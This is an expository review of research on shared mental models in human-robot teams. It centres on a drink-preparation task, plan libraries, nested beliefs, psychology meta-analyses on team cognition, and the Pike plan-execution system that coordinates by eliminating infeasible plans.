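# Shared mental models of task routines in human-robot teams, and what fails when feasible plans are not common knowledge

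## The task, the team and the plans open to them

Human-robot teaming is the part of robotics that studies people and robots working together on one task, where each can see what the other does and choose actions to fit. Psychologists say teammates have a shared mental model when they understand the task and one another in sufficiently similar ways, and roboticists have adopted the term. Such a model includes a view of which ways of doing the task can succeed. A human and a robot who hold the same view, and who can each count on the other to hold it, often don't need to talk. If their views differ and neither notices, the task can fail even when both act sensibly.

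Zhang and Williams (2023), in *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs about Plans*, use a deliberately small example in which a robot and a human prepare a drink. The robot can use its arm to fetch either a mug or a glass. The human can either brew coffee or take orange juice from the fridge. Under the one constraint, C1, they succeed only if they serve coffee in the mug or juice in the glass.

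### Four combinations, two of which work

Two choices with two options each make four combinations, and C1 strikes out half of them.

| Container (robot fetches) | Drink (human takes) | Under C1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| mug | coffee | allowed |
| mug | juice | forbidden |
| glass | coffee | forbidden |
| glass | juice | allowed |

Each open choice is a decision variable with a fixed list of options. The drink task has two decision variables, the container (mug or glass) and the drink (coffee or juice). A candidate plan consists of one option for each variable, and each row of the table shows one candidate plan. A constraint is a condition that the chosen options must meet together. C1 is written (mug ∧ coffee) ∨ (glass ∧ juice), where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or".

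A plan library specifies a set of candidate plans, together with the choices, ordering rules and constraints that determine which of them are feasible. Zhang and Williams write it as ⟨V, E, O, C⟩. V holds the decision variables, such as which container to use. E holds the events, which are actions being carried out, such as the robot picking up the mug. Each event has a condition for belonging to the plan, so picking up the mug belongs exactly when the container chosen is "mug". O holds the ordering rules and C the constraints. This format avoids listing the candidate plans one by one, which is useful because ten two-way choices already produce 1,024 of them.

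An ordering rule requires one event to come before another. The drink task as first stated has no such rule, so the team can start with either the container or the drink in each of the two permitted combinations, which gives four sequences. If the container must come first, only two sequences remain. A human who then starts by taking the coffee fails the task, even though coffee in a mug is a permitted combination. Freedom of order is worth keeping where it exists. Paster Shainkopf and Mirsky (2026), in *Theory of Mind through Partially Ordered Plans*, argue for plan libraries that hold several valid orders of action under one goal, because a single fixed sequence does not capture how flexibly people behave.

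Constraints can come from missing supplies or limited time, as well as from which things go together. *Watching and Acting Together* (Levine and Williams, 2018) has a predecessor of the drink task that divides the roles differently. A person, Alice, picks the mug or the glass, and the robot fetches coffee grounds or juice. Alice cannot make coffee without the grounds. She also has seven minutes to get both food and drink ready. Coffee and a toasted bagel take longer than that, so the time limit rules out the combination even though the cups and ingredients allow it.

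A feasible plan is a candidate plan that satisfies every constraint and can still be completed from the current point, so feasibility changes as the work goes on. The drink task starts with two feasible plans. Once the robot has picked up the mug, only one remains, mug with coffee. If the human then takes the juice, none remain, and execution has failed by Zhang and Williams's definition. Execution succeeds when the team has carried out every event of some feasible plan in a permitted order.

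In the 2023 model, actions can add restrictions but never lift them. This is stricter than a real kitchen, where somebody would put the mug back. The drink task is therefore best read as a stand-in for jobs whose steps are hard to undo, such as a search in which a team commits to one part of a building. When a step is easy to undo, the same mistake wastes only a few seconds.

A team's task routines are the feasible plans for reaching its goal. For the drink task, these are mug with coffee and glass with juice. A robot that has C1 in its plan library can work out both routines unaided, but the human may not have the same two plans in mind.

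### Equal partners

Zhang and Williams put the two agents in what they call an equal partner setting, where neither gives the other orders. The idea goes back to *Improved Human-Robot Team Performance Using Chaski, A Human-Inspired Plan Execution System* (Shah, Wiken and colleagues, 2011). The paper describes Chaski, a program that chooses and schedules a robot's actions while it works with a person, and distinguishes two styles of teamwork, "Equal Partners" and "Leader and Assistant". Equal partners each choose their own actions and timing, without settling beforehand who will do what, and each assumes the other is free to do the same.

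Partners can have equal authority without having equal abilities. In Shah and colleagues' block-building experiment, only the human could assemble the structures, but either partner could fetch the bags of parts. Fetching took the human 15 to 30 seconds and the robot 65 to 120. The drink task divides the labour completely, since only the robot fetches containers and only the human takes drinks. Whoever moves first still decides for both, because the drink is settled if the robot fetches the mug, and the container is settled if the human takes the juice.

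The two kitchen examples differ in which choices have owners. Pike, the program Levine and Williams built to run a robot in such a team, separates the robot's decision variables from those that belong to the human or to nature. In the 2023 drink task, only the actions have owners. Nobody owns the choice of drink, so the robot may announce that it will be coffee even though the human brews it.

Partners of this kind already need a good deal of common ground. Shah and colleagues assume that teammates fully know one another's capabilities, and they give Chaski a shared plan as input, which serves the same purpose as a shared mental model in a human team. Their design therefore does not have to establish this common ground.

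### Belief, intent and theory of mind

A belief is whatever an agent takes to be true. For a robot, a belief is a stored description that it plans from. The robot in the drink task believes C1 because C1 is in its plan library.

A false belief is one that does not match the facts. For example, a human who thinks that any container can go with any drink counts four feasible plans when there are two.

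A nested belief is a belief about another agent's belief, such as the robot's belief that the human thinks any cup will do. A nested belief can be wrong whether or not the belief it describes is correct. For example, the robot may think the human doesn't know C1 when the human does, or make the opposite error.

Common knowledge is knowledge that everyone has, that everyone knows everyone has, and so on without end. Suppose the robot has C1 stored by its programmer, and the human has read it on a note on the fridge. The robot and the human both know the rule, but neither has reason to think the other does. If the human reads the note aloud, and it is plain to both that the robot has understood, C1 becomes common knowledge between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) explains that open announcements can add something in this way even when everybody already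 knew the fact. If the note were wrong, reading it aloud would produce mutual belief, which has the same endless structure but may be false.

An intent is the feasible plan an agent has chosen. The human may have decided on coffee before touching anything. Even if the robot and the human agree on which two plans are feasible, the robot may not know which one the human is following. It can ask, or wait for the human to reach for something. An adaptation is a choice of one's own actions to suit what a teammate has done or will do, without speaking, such as waiting for the human's move and then fetching the container that fits.

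Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs and intents to others and use these to predict their actions. Wellman (2024), in *Theory of Mind*, treats it as an everyday ability that people use whenever they see someone as doing what that person believes will get them what they want. A robot with a theory of mind would predict that a human who thinks any cup will do might take juice even when the mug is already on the counter. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, use "second-order" theory of mind for the ability to infer what one agent believes about another agent's beliefs, for instance whether the human realises that the robot knows C1.

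### Disagreeing about the world, the goal and the plans

Teammates can hold different beliefs about the state of the world. For example, the human may think there is juice in the fridge when the robot has seen that the carton is empty. Much of the work on nested belief concerns facts of this sort. In Callaghan and colleagues' experiment, people taught a sorting rule to an artificial learner by placing cards in bins. The learner tracked both which rule it believed was correct and what the teacher thought it had understood so far, and it could speak up when the teacher seemed to have misjudged its progress. In the analysed data from 30 participants, teachers gave significantly more informative demonstrations to this learner.

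Teammates can also differ about the goal, as when the human is making a drink for a guest while the robot is clearing the table. Research on legible planning, in which a robot picks actions that make its goal easy to recognize, deals with nested beliefs about goals. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) expresses these as "R thinks that [O thinks that R's goal is G]", where R is the robot and O is a person observing it.

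A human and a robot can disagree about which plans are feasible even when they see the same objects and share a goal. For example, both may see the same mug and carton and want to get the drink made, but differ over whether it is acceptable to serve juice in a mug. We focus on this kind of disagreement here.

Computer scientists met this problem earlier, in programs that inferred a user's plan from the user's questions. In 1986 Pollack pointed out, in *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers*, that these programs were built on the assumption that user and program had identical beliefs about what actions do. In one example, a user wants to stop Tom from reading a mail file and asks how to set its permissions to "faculty-read only". If no such setting exists, the user cannot carry out the plan. If the setting exists but Tom is the system manager,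 to whom permissions do not apply, the user can carry out the plan but it will not keep Tom out. A helpful answer has to be different in the two cases. Both faults have counterparts in the drink task. A plan that needs a glass from a shelf beyond the robot's reach is impossible for the robot to carry out, whereas anybody can put juice in a mug, but doing so does not complete the task.

Pollack concluded that an agent has a plan when it believes that it can perform certain acts and that they will bring about its goal, and intends to perform them for that reason. These beliefs can be wrong, so it is normal to have a plan that is not feasible, and such a plan feels no different from a feasible one to the person who has it.

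One could object that the boundary is artificial, since a glass being out of reach is a fact about the world and could be classed as a disagreement about state. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) does treat all these disagreements together. The robot's planning model contains its information about the state, its goals and its account of what actions do, and the human has a version of that model which may differ in any part. The robot's behaviour looks inexplicable when its best plan has a higher cost, by the human's version, than the plan the human would have expected. For example, if the robot reaches past a nearby mug for a distant glass, a human who thinks any cup will do sees no point in the detour, whatever the source of the misunderstanding.

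Beliefs about plans do rest on beliefs about the world, as the objection says, but a robot deciding what to do next mostly needs to know which plans its teammate thinks are still open, and often doesn't need to know why. A cracked glass, a high shelf and a house rule against glassware are different facts, but each rules out the glass-with-juice plan. Many other facts, such as the colour of the mug, have no effect on which plans are open.

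Zhang and Williams build this into their logic. Each possible situation that an agent considers is a set of constraints on plans, where older systems would have had a set of facts. They can then state the misunderstanding in the drink task in one line:

B_R ¬sat(mug ∧ juice) ∧ B_R B_H sat(mug ∧ juice)

Here B_R stands for "the robot believes", B_H for "the human believes", ¬ for "not", and sat(…) for "some feasible plan allows this". The robot believes that no feasible plan puts juice in a mug, and it believes that the human believes one does. In the 2023 model, the two agents see all of each other's actions and share the ordering rules, and they differ only over constraints such as C1. Zhang (2024), in *Effective Teamwork Using a Theory of Mind Over Plans*, presents reasoning about plans as a complement to reasoning about states. This seems right, since a robot that tracked only the list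 would know that the glass was ruled out but not that a footstool would make it an option again.

MIT AeroAstro's *AI assistant monitors teamwork to promote effective collaboration* recounts that Zhang saw the human version of the problem on a 2018 research cruise around Hawaii. The crew was mapping underwater terrain, and its members could have different ideas of which tasks had to be done as conditions changed.

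Pike cannot represent such differences, because it treats the feasible plans as common knowledge. Levine and Williams also assume that the human is rational, meaning that they never knowingly make incompatible choices. A human who sees the robot pick up the mug and then takes the juice is still rational by this definition if, as far as they know, any cup will do. What goes wrong if the robot mistakenly treats its own list of feasible plans as the human's?

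## What teammates share when they share a mental model, and whether it helps

A mistake of this kind matters only if teams depend on matching views of the task. Psychologists have studied whether they do since about 1990, when Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas, who worked with military teams, noticed that expert teams often coordinate without speaking. In a 1993 chapter with Sharolyn Converse, they attributed this to shared mental models.

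A mental model is the knowledge a person uses to describe, explain and predict how something works. Somebody who knows that juice doesn't go in mugs can see a teammate pick up a mug, infer that coffee comes next, and start brewing it without being asked. If both teammates' models give the same predictions, each can act early on what the other is about to do.

The 1993 chapter proposed that each team member has as many as four models. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of this literature, lists them as models of the task, the equipment, the team and how the team interacts. In the drink task, the rule C1 is part of the task model, and how the coffee machine works is part of the equipment model. The team model covers traits of the other member, such as the human's tendency to decide on a drink before touching anything. The interaction model covers who does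 what and who gives information to whom.

Later researchers mostly merged the four into a taskwork model, which covers the job, and a teamwork model, which covers whoever is doing it. A plan library is a taskwork model written for a machine, whereas the robot's belief that the human thinks any cup will do is part of its teamwork model. A robot can therefore have a perfect model of the task and still misjudge its partner.

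### Similar, accurate and complementary knowledge

Similarity is how closely teammates' models match each other, and accuracy is how closely those models match the facts or, where nobody can establish the facts, an expert's view. Nancy Cooke, who studies how to measure team knowledge, pointed out in 2000 that "all team members could have similar knowledge and they could all be wrong". If neither the human nor the robot knows C1, they agree perfectly but may still end up with juice in the mug.

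Sometimes people can coordinate as long as their mental models are similar. People passing in a corridor do equally well if everyone keeps right or everyone keeps left. Partly for this reason, researchers disagree about whether a shared mental model has to be accurate. According to the 2022 review, Jonker and colleagues define a shared model by the questions that two people's models can both answer and how far the answers agree, whether or not the answers are right. By that definition, a team that wrongly believes there is juice in a mug still has a shared mental model, though a bad one.

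Specialists also need what psychologists call transactive memory, where each member knows different things and everyone knows whom to ask. A team can therefore leave some knowledge with one member. In the drink task, only the human needs to know how to work the coffee machine. But both the human and the robot need to know C1, because it ties the robot's choice of container to the human's choice of drink, and either of them can break it. Both also need to know of any limit on one member that rules out a plan, such as a shelf the robot can't reach.

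### How researchers measure a match

Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they approximate it from people's answers to questions. In one common method, they list the main concepts of a task, and each team member, working alone, rates how closely related each pair of concepts is (45 pairs for ten concepts). A program called Pathfinder turns each person's ratings into a network that keeps only the strongest links, and an index called C measures how much two networks overlap. To calculate C, researchers divide the number of neighbours a concept has in both networks by the number it has in at least one, then average the results across all concepts.

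In a simplified case with four concepts (mug, glass, coffee and juice), Ana links mug with coffee and glass with juice. Ben makes the same links and adds one between mug and juice. Coffee and glass each score 1 because their neighbours match exactly. Mug and juice each score 0.5 because Ana and Ben agree on only one of two neighbours. The average is 0.75, which suggests good agreement even though they disagree about whether juice goes in a mug. The index gives no extra weight to a disagreement that would ruin the task.

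Other researchers have people arrange concepts on a map, sort cards or fill in rating-scale questionnaires. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, pooled 23 studies to find out whether the choice of method matters. They report ρ, the average correlation across studies corrected for unreliable measurement, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Teams with more similar mental models tended to perform better whichever method the researchers used (ρ = .33 overall). The correlation with team process, meaning what members do to coordinate, did depend on the method. It was .27 for pairwise ratings and −.05 for questionnaires. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus think this is because questionnaires capture what people know but not how they organise it. They also warn that some of these comparisons rest on very few studies (six with pairwise ratings and five with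 questionnaires).

In all these methods, each person answers alone, so the score measures whether two people agree but not whether they know that they agree. Two people who have each read the note on the fridge would get full marks even if neither knew that the other had read it. For a separate measure, perceived mutual understanding, members report how similar they believe their views are. This measure also correlates with performance, according to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*. But members can be wrong to believe that they understand each other, and that belief still falls far short of common knowledge of which plans will work.

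### What happens in human teams

In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000), Mathieu and colleagues had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a combat simulator on a personal computer. A network algorithm turned the students' pairwise ratings into similarity scores for each pair's task models and team models. Pairs with more similar models of either kind went on to coordinate and perform better. Once the analysis controlled for coordination, similarity no longer predicted performance. This fits the 1993 explanation that similar models help by letting people anticipate each other.

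Lim and Klein (2006) argue that similar models should be especially useful when a team has little time to talk. They studied 71 military combat teams in the field, and the 2022 review reports that similarity of both taskwork and teamwork models predicted performance in these teams too.

*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, a larger meta-analysis by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, also from 2010, pooled 65 studies covering 3,738 teams. It included studies of complementary knowledge as well as studies of similar and accurate models.

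| What the team has | ρ with team process | ρ with performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar models | .33 | .30 |
| Accurate models | .32 | .34 |
| Complementary knowledge | .62 | .44 |

A correlation of .30 is modest but useful. If similarity and performance are both normally distributed, about 60 percent of teams with above-median similarity also perform above the median, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

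Much of the wide lead that complementary knowledge has in the table may come from how researchers measured it. Many of the studies used a broad scale for transactive memory that includes how well members coordinate their tasks, so we would expect it to predict coordination. In studies that measured only whether members had specialised knowledge, the correlation with performance falls to .35, close to the figures for similar and accurate models.

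The correlation between similarity and performance also varied with how performance was measured. It was .25 when researchers used an objective measure, such as a simulation score, and .37 when they used a person's rating. Raters may give a team credit for appearing to share an understanding.

The closest human counterpart to a person and a robot working in a kitchen is what DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus call an action team, such as a surgical team or a combat crew, whose members coordinate physical tasks under time pressure. The two researchers expected similar and accurate mental models to matter most to these teams. The models did matter more to action teams than to decision-making teams for team process (.33 against .15), but they mattered less for performance (.25 against .40). The .25 is probably the better guide to what a robot designer can expect.

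DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found a correlation of ρ = .38 between team cognition of all kinds and performance. Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning team cognition*, pooled 107 studies and found a similar correlation of .35, though the effect varied with the team's make-up and circumstances.

None of this establishes that making two people's models more alike would make them a better team. Working well together may bring people to see the task alike, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus expect influence in both directions. Good training or able members could also produce both similar models and good results, without either causing the other. In the flight simulator study, the similarity scores predicted what the pairs did afterwards. This makes it less likely that good teamwork produced the similarity, but training or ability could still explain both.

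The pooled correlation between similar or accurate models and performance is almost the same in experiments (.31) as in other studies (.32). But the experiments don't settle whether sharing a model helps, because many experimenters never measure the models. As the 2022 review points out, they give a team a shared display or extra training and assume that a shared model follows. A shared display also gives each person more information, which could help even if their models were no more alike. A clean test would change how well two people's models match without making either person's knowledge better or worse. This is hard to do with people but somewhat easier with a robot, because its programmers decide what it stores.

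### Swapping roles with a robot

Cooke and colleagues found in 1998 that team members often learn more about each other's roles as they gain experience, and that teams perform better as this happens. Human teams sometimes speed up this learning through cross-training, in which members practise each other's jobs.

Stefanos Nikolaidis and Julie Shah adapted the method for robots in *Human-Robot Cross-Training* (2013). In their task, a person places screws and a robot drills them. Some people like to place all the screws before any drilling starts, while others want the robot to drill each one straight away. Both orders work, so the pair has to settle on one.

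Training took place in a virtual environment and alternated between two phases. In the first phase, the person and the robot did their own jobs, and the robot updated its estimate of how the person would act. In the second, they swapped jobs, and the robot treated the person's drilling as a demonstration of how the person wanted it done. Nikolaidis and Shah compared this with a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which the person scored the robot's actions as good or bad.

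Thirty-six people took part. Those who had cross-trained later spent more of the task working at the same time as the robot and less of it waiting. They also trusted the robot more and had a higher opinion of its performance.

These results suggest that a person and a robot can build a workable shared model by practising together, at least for a small task. They are weaker evidence that sharing the model caused the benefit. A demonstration contains more information than a score, so the cross-trained robot may just have learned faster. The person and the robot also had the same feasible orders available to them. The robot learned which one its partner preferred, which is an intent in this report's terms.

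### Two robots with one knowledge base

In *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates* (2020), Gervits, Thurston and colleagues tested a more literal kind of sharing. A participant in a virtual-reality room played an astronaut orbiting Mars. The main job was to mark landmarks on a map as a rover called them out once a minute. Meanwhile, tubes in the spacecraft's three wings kept breaking, and the participant had to shut off a damaged tube before one of two robots could repair it. The robots worked on their own initiative but also took spoken orders.

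Each robot reasoned from explicit statements about each agent, such as what it could do, where it was, what it was working on and whom it had to obey. In one condition the two robots shared a single knowledge base, and in the second each had its own copy, which did not update when the other robot did something. Participants could tell one robot what the other was doing, but they seldom did.

The robots followed the same decision rules in both conditions. Under one rule, a robot that had finished in a wing went to the next wing without a robot in it. A robot with outdated information about its partner often went to the wrong place, such as a wing its partner had just dealt with, and each such trip took about 30 seconds.

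| Measure (average per team) | Separate knowledge | Shared knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time the team kept going | 516 s | 689 s |
| Landmarks marked correctly | 63% | 81% |
| Damaged tubes repaired | 35% | 54% |
| Time to repair a tube | 160 s | 138 s |

The first three differences were statistically significant and the last was not. People didn't report a lighter workload with the better-informed robots. They seem to have put the effort they saved into the map.

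Gervits and colleagues ran a small experiment, recruiting 36 people and analysing data from 26, 13 in each condition. They excluded two people for technical faults and eight for failing to follow instructions, which they judged by a very short run or a score of zero on the map. Run length and map score were also outcome measures, so these eight exclusions could have shifted the result in either direction.

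The two robots shared the knowledge base with each other but not with the human. Gervits and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a model shared with the human to future work. Their result shows that a person gets more done with two robots that keep each other informed, but not how a robot should deal with a person who has a different idea of which plans are feasible.

### A coach that notices diverging intents

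In *Socratic*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tried to repair a team's shared model during a task, using an AI coach of the same name. The coach monitors a team of two, estimates what each member is trying to do, and interrupts when their intents don't fit together. Nobody had tested earlier programs of this sort, such as TARS, on teams with human members. Each team in the Socratic experiments had one person and one simulated robot.

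The teams did two tasks on a website. In Movers, Alice and Rob have to carry three boxes to a truck. Lifting a box takes both of them, so they must go to the same one, but they can move the boxes in any order. Each teammate sees only part of the scene, and they cannot talk. The score is 150 minus the number of time steps they take.

In Flood, a police car and a fire truck have 30 time steps to rescue seven people. One person is at City Hall and two are at a campsite, and either vehicle can rescue these three alone. The other four are at a mall, which the vehicles can reach only after repairing one of two bridges together. The team does best if it splits up for some rescues and works together for others. The vehicles see each other only at the same location or at a landmark.

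To train the coach, Seo and colleagues recorded 40 people playing each task four times with the robot, for a total of 160 games per task. People clicked on the place they were heading for as they played, then watched a replay and corrected their clicks. A learning program used the recordings and 30 percent of these labels to model how people with a given intent behave. When the researchers simulated the model with a fixed intent, it completed the step matching that intent within 20 time steps 79 percent of the time in Movers and 58 percent in Flood.

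During a game, the coach works backwards from what each member does to the intent most likely to have produced it. It then estimates the score the team can expect with these intents, g(x̂), and the score it could expect if both members followed the best joint plan, g(x\*). It interrupts when

g(x\*) − g(x̂) > c + δ

where c is the cost of an interruption and δ is a margin that prevents interruptions for tiny gains. In Movers c was one time step and δ was 5. The coach therefore ignores a mismatch that would do little harm. When it does interrupt, it pauses the game, says that it has spotted a chance to improve the teamwork, and recommends a specific move. The person has to click "Confirm" to carry on, but is free to ignore the advice.

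Seo and colleagues then ran a randomized trial in which only one group had the coach. Sixty-one people completed it, and the analysis used the first 30 in each group. Everyone played one practice game and three test games of each task. In Movers, coached teams averaged 90.8 points and uncoached teams 78.6, so the coached teams finished about 12 time steps sooner, even after deducting one step per interruption. In Flood, coached teams rescued an average of 6.1 people and uncoached teams 5.3. The coach interrupted about four times per game in Movers and about twice in Flood.

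The reported significance levels (p < .001 for Movers and p < .01 for Flood) look too strong. With 30 people per group and the averages and spreads that Seo and colleagues give, an ordinary t-test yields about .007 for Movers and .06 for Flood. They may have counted each person's three test games as independent observations, even though games played by the same person are not independent. The benefit still looks solid in Movers, but less so in Flood.

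It is also unclear whether the benefit came from correcting mismatched intents or from good advice in general. The coach sees the whole scene, which neither player does, and tells the person what to do, so its advice might also have helped when the intents matched. To separate the two explanations, one could test a coach that only says "you two may be heading for different boxes", or one that gives advice without checking for a mismatch. Without such a comparison, Seo and colleagues have shown that a well-informed coach helps, and that it can do so with few interruptions by speaking up only when it expects intents to clash.

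The misunderstandings in these games are also milder than the one in the drink task. Alice and Rob both know that any order of boxes will do. They have the same task routines but choose differently among them, and they can fix this by saying which box comes next. If Rob believed that one of the boxes had to stay behind, he wouldn't help Alice lift it even if she told him it was next.

### Shared records and a shared basis for action

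The robot experiments used sessions short enough that whatever the team shared at the start was still relevant at the end. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Microsoft Research, November 2026), Lindley, Burlin and colleagues examine work that lasts for months. They argue that people and AI agents can have access to the same records and still lack a shared basis for action, because the records don't change as the work does.

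Lindley and colleagues draw on three cases. In the first, a small scientific team kept its notes, data definitions and specifications in a repository that both people and agents could read. When an agent asked three members of the team the same question, it got three different answers. In the second, the members of a machine-learning research team believed they were pursuing the same objective but had slightly different ideas about the priorities or next steps, and often didn't notice until the next meeting. The third case is the repository Lindley and colleagues use for their own work. Agents there consulted the written goals first, some of which were out of date. The discussions in which people had changed their minds were often somewhere among 186 meeting transcripts, if anyone had recorded them.

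Lindley and colleagues call these cases "illustrative and generative rather than confirmatory", and nobody has yet tested the framework they build on them. The first case involves four participants, the second seven, and the third the researchers' own team. They cite one result that points the same way, a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which giving AI agents files of background context raised costs and did not generally improve their success.

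The argument counts more against engineers who equate a common database with a shared model than against psychologists, who were always interested in what people expect of each other. It also helps explain why a common database was enough for the robots in the spacecraft. Both had the same entries and the same program for acting on them, so if a wing was marked as occupied, neither went there. A person who read the same entry might think it was out of date or meant for somebody else.

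If Lindley and colleagues are right, a shared mental model has to include whether each rule in it currently applies. Suppose the human and the robot have both read the note on the fridge that states C1, and each knows that the other has. The human thinks the note was for last week's party, while the robot thinks it applies today, so the robot counts two feasible plans and the human four. Asking each of them what the note says would not reveal this disagreement.

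Lindley and colleagues also describe how shared understanding changes over time, in a cycle where teammates build a basis for action, act on it, diverge and rebuild it. They think a team can safely leave many differences unresolved. They worry about moments when someone is about to act on a record of uncertain status and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. One example is fetching the mug in a kitchen where nobody puts anything back.

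Zhang and Williams's version of the drink task leaves out most sources of drift, because both agents see every action and C1 applies throughout. If the two start with the same feasible plans, and each can count on the other to have them, their models stay matched as they work.

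## Coordinating without talk from a common set of plans

A robot that works from the same set of feasible plans as its partner can coordinate by elimination. Each action by either of them rules out some plans, and the robot picks its next action from those that remain. Pike, a program that Levine and Williams introduced in *Concurrent Plan Recognition and Execution for Human-Robot Teams* (2014), works this way. Their 2018 paper gives a fuller algorithm and larger tests.

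Before Pike, most researchers worked on only one part of the problem. Some wrote programs that inferred what a person was trying to do but took no part in the task. Others built robots that could recover from mishaps such as a dropped part but did not model the choices a person might make. Levine and Williams argue that one calculation can both infer a person's intentions and adapt to mishaps.

### From actions to constraints

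Pike needs a plan that somebody has written in advance, with the open choices marked. In the breakfast example, Alice takes the mug or the glass, the robot fetches coffee grounds or a carton of juice, and Alice then makes coffee or pours juice. The plan gives a shortest and a longest duration for each action. Pike also needs each action's preconditions (what must be true before it can happen) and effects (what it makes true).

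Pike derives the rule that coffee goes with the mug, which this input doesn't state. It does this before the task starts by looking for causal links, which run from an action that makes something true to a later action that needs it to be true. Alice having a mug is an effect of getting the mug and a precondition of pouring coffee, so a causal link connects the two actions. The link doesn't exist if Alice takes the glass instead, so Pike labels each link with the choices it depends on, here "container = mug".

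Another action can break a causal link by undoing the effect too early. If the robot also had to tidy the counter, it might put the coffee grounds away before Alice had used them. The 2014 version of Pike rejected a plan when it couldn't determine in advance whether such an action would come before or after the one it might disrupt. The 2018 version adds its own choice of when the action happens, so the robot tidies up either before it fetches the grounds or after Alice has made the coffee.

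Pike then turns the links into constraints. Whenever the team carries out an action, each of its preconditions needs at least one causal link whose label holds. For Alice's drink this gives

coffee → (mug ∧ grounds)

juice → (glass ∧ carton)

where → means "requires", "coffee" and "juice" are what Alice finally pours, and "grounds" and "carton" are what the robot fetches. Three two-way choices make eight candidate plans, and these constraints leave two.

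During the task, Pike has to check repeatedly whether any feasible plan remains. Levine and Williams prove that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly for every large plan. Pike therefore does most of the computation before the task starts. It stores the smallest sets of choices that are enough to make a plan feasible, which logicians call prime implicants. If Alice also chose between two identical spoons, there would be four feasible plans, but Pike would still store only two entries, because the set {mug, grounds, coffee} would cover both coffee plans.

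### One deduction with two uses

Once the task begins, a separate program tracks the human's actions and reports their choices to Pike. When the researchers demonstrated the kitchen example in a robotics testbed, they put markers on the objects so that a camera could track them. If the mug moved and the robot wasn't moving it, the program reported that the human had taken the mug. Pike adds each report to its constraints. Before the robot acts, Pike tries adding the proposed action and allows it only if at least one feasible plan is left.

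The drink task is small enough to follow all the way through. Zhang and Williams give each action a variable that becomes true once somebody has carried it out, such as e_mug for picking up the mug. The constraints at the start are

(mug ∧ coffee) ∨ (glass ∧ juice)

e_mug → mug, e_glass → glass, e_coffee → coffee, e_juice → juice

The first line is C1, and the second says that picking up an item settles the choice it belongs to. The deduction then runs as follows:

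1. The robot picks up the mug, which makes e_mug true.
2. Since e_mug requires mug, the container is the mug and cannot be the glass.
3. Without the glass, "glass ∧ juice" is false, so C1 can hold only if "mug ∧ coffee" is true. The drink must be coffee.
4. If the human now took the juice, e_juice would require the drink to be juice as well as coffee. No feasible plan would remain, so the constraints rule juice out.

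Because the robot moved first, "coffee" is a prediction about the human. If the human moves first and takes the coffee, the same constraints give "mug", which is what the robot should fetch. Levine and Williams define an intent as a set of values for the human's choices and an adaptation as a set of values for the robot's. The constraints link the two, so Pike doesn't need separate programs to recognise intent and respond to it.

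The robot can also act before it knows the human's full intent. Suppose the kitchen also had tea, which went in the same mug. A human who reached for the mug might want either one, but the robot could already boil the water that both drinks need.

### Seven minutes for breakfast

Alice's full plan includes food, either a bagel or cereal, and the robot fetches cream cheese for the bagel or milk for the cereal. Making coffee takes three to five minutes, and Alice needs at least another minute to get the mug and pour. Her seven-minute limit leaves at most three minutes for food, which isn't enough to toast a bagel. Pike computes this from the durations before the task starts and adds the constraint ¬(bagel ∧ coffee).

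Now Alice takes the mug. The robot can infer that she is making coffee, because she can't pour juice without a glass, so it has to fetch the grounds. Coffee rules out the bagel, so she must be having cereal, and the robot also has to fetch the milk. If she had taken the glass instead, the robot would have known to bring the juice carton, but not whether she was having cereal or a bagel.

Accidents narrow the options in the same way. In one of Levine and Williams's examples, Alice has taken the glass when her cat knocks the toaster oven to the floor and breaks it. She can no longer have a bagel, so the robot fetches milk. If Alice has taken the mug and it then falls and breaks, no feasible plan is left, and Pike reports the failure immediately instead of waiting until she is ready to pour.

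Levine and Williams prove that Pike allows an action exactly when the team could still succeed after it. Pike therefore keeps at least one feasible plan open, but it may rule out the others, and when several actions pass the test it picks one arbitrarily. In the drink task, it could fetch the mug at the outset, leaving only coffee for a human who wanted juice. The proof also does not guarantee that the human will follow a plan that remains feasible.

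### What the simulations measured

Levine and Williams tested whether a robot does better to keep several possible intents open than to guess one at the start. They generated 2,000 artificial problems in which the human makes a series of choices between two or three options, and the robot must match each choice with one of its own. Eight two-way choices, for example, allow 256 possible intents.

They compared Pike with a modified version of Kirk, an earlier program for carrying out plans. This version guessed all the human's choices before starting and fixed the robot's actions to fit. Whenever the human did something else, the robot had to undo its mistake and replan, just as a robot holding the coffee grounds has to put them down before picking up the juice. Undoing a mistake took half the wrong action's minimum duration.

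Pike never replanned. The guessing program replanned more often as the number of possible intents grew, roughly in proportion to the number of choices the human made. This is expected, since a program guessing the two-way choices of a human who chooses at random will get about half of them wrong. Levine and Williams prove that Pike's perfect record follows from the design of the problems. Each human choice comes before the robot choice that depends on it, and only one robot choice fits, so a program that observes the human's choice before acting never needs to replan.

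Pike also finished the tasks 13.4 percent faster on average. Most of this advantage came from the time the other program spent undoing mistakes, which depended on a delay the researchers had set. Without those delays, the advantage falls to 2.2 percent. This difference is small, but it suggests that keeping track of many intents takes less time than replanning repeatedly, even in problems where replanning was unusually quick.

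A robot that waited for each human choice should have done about as well as Pike on these problems. Unlike a robot that only waits, Pike can infer later choices from earlier ones, such as a choice of cereal from a choice of the mug. None of the 2,000 problems links choices in this way, so the 13.4 percent reflects the harm done by blind guessing more than the benefit of elimination.

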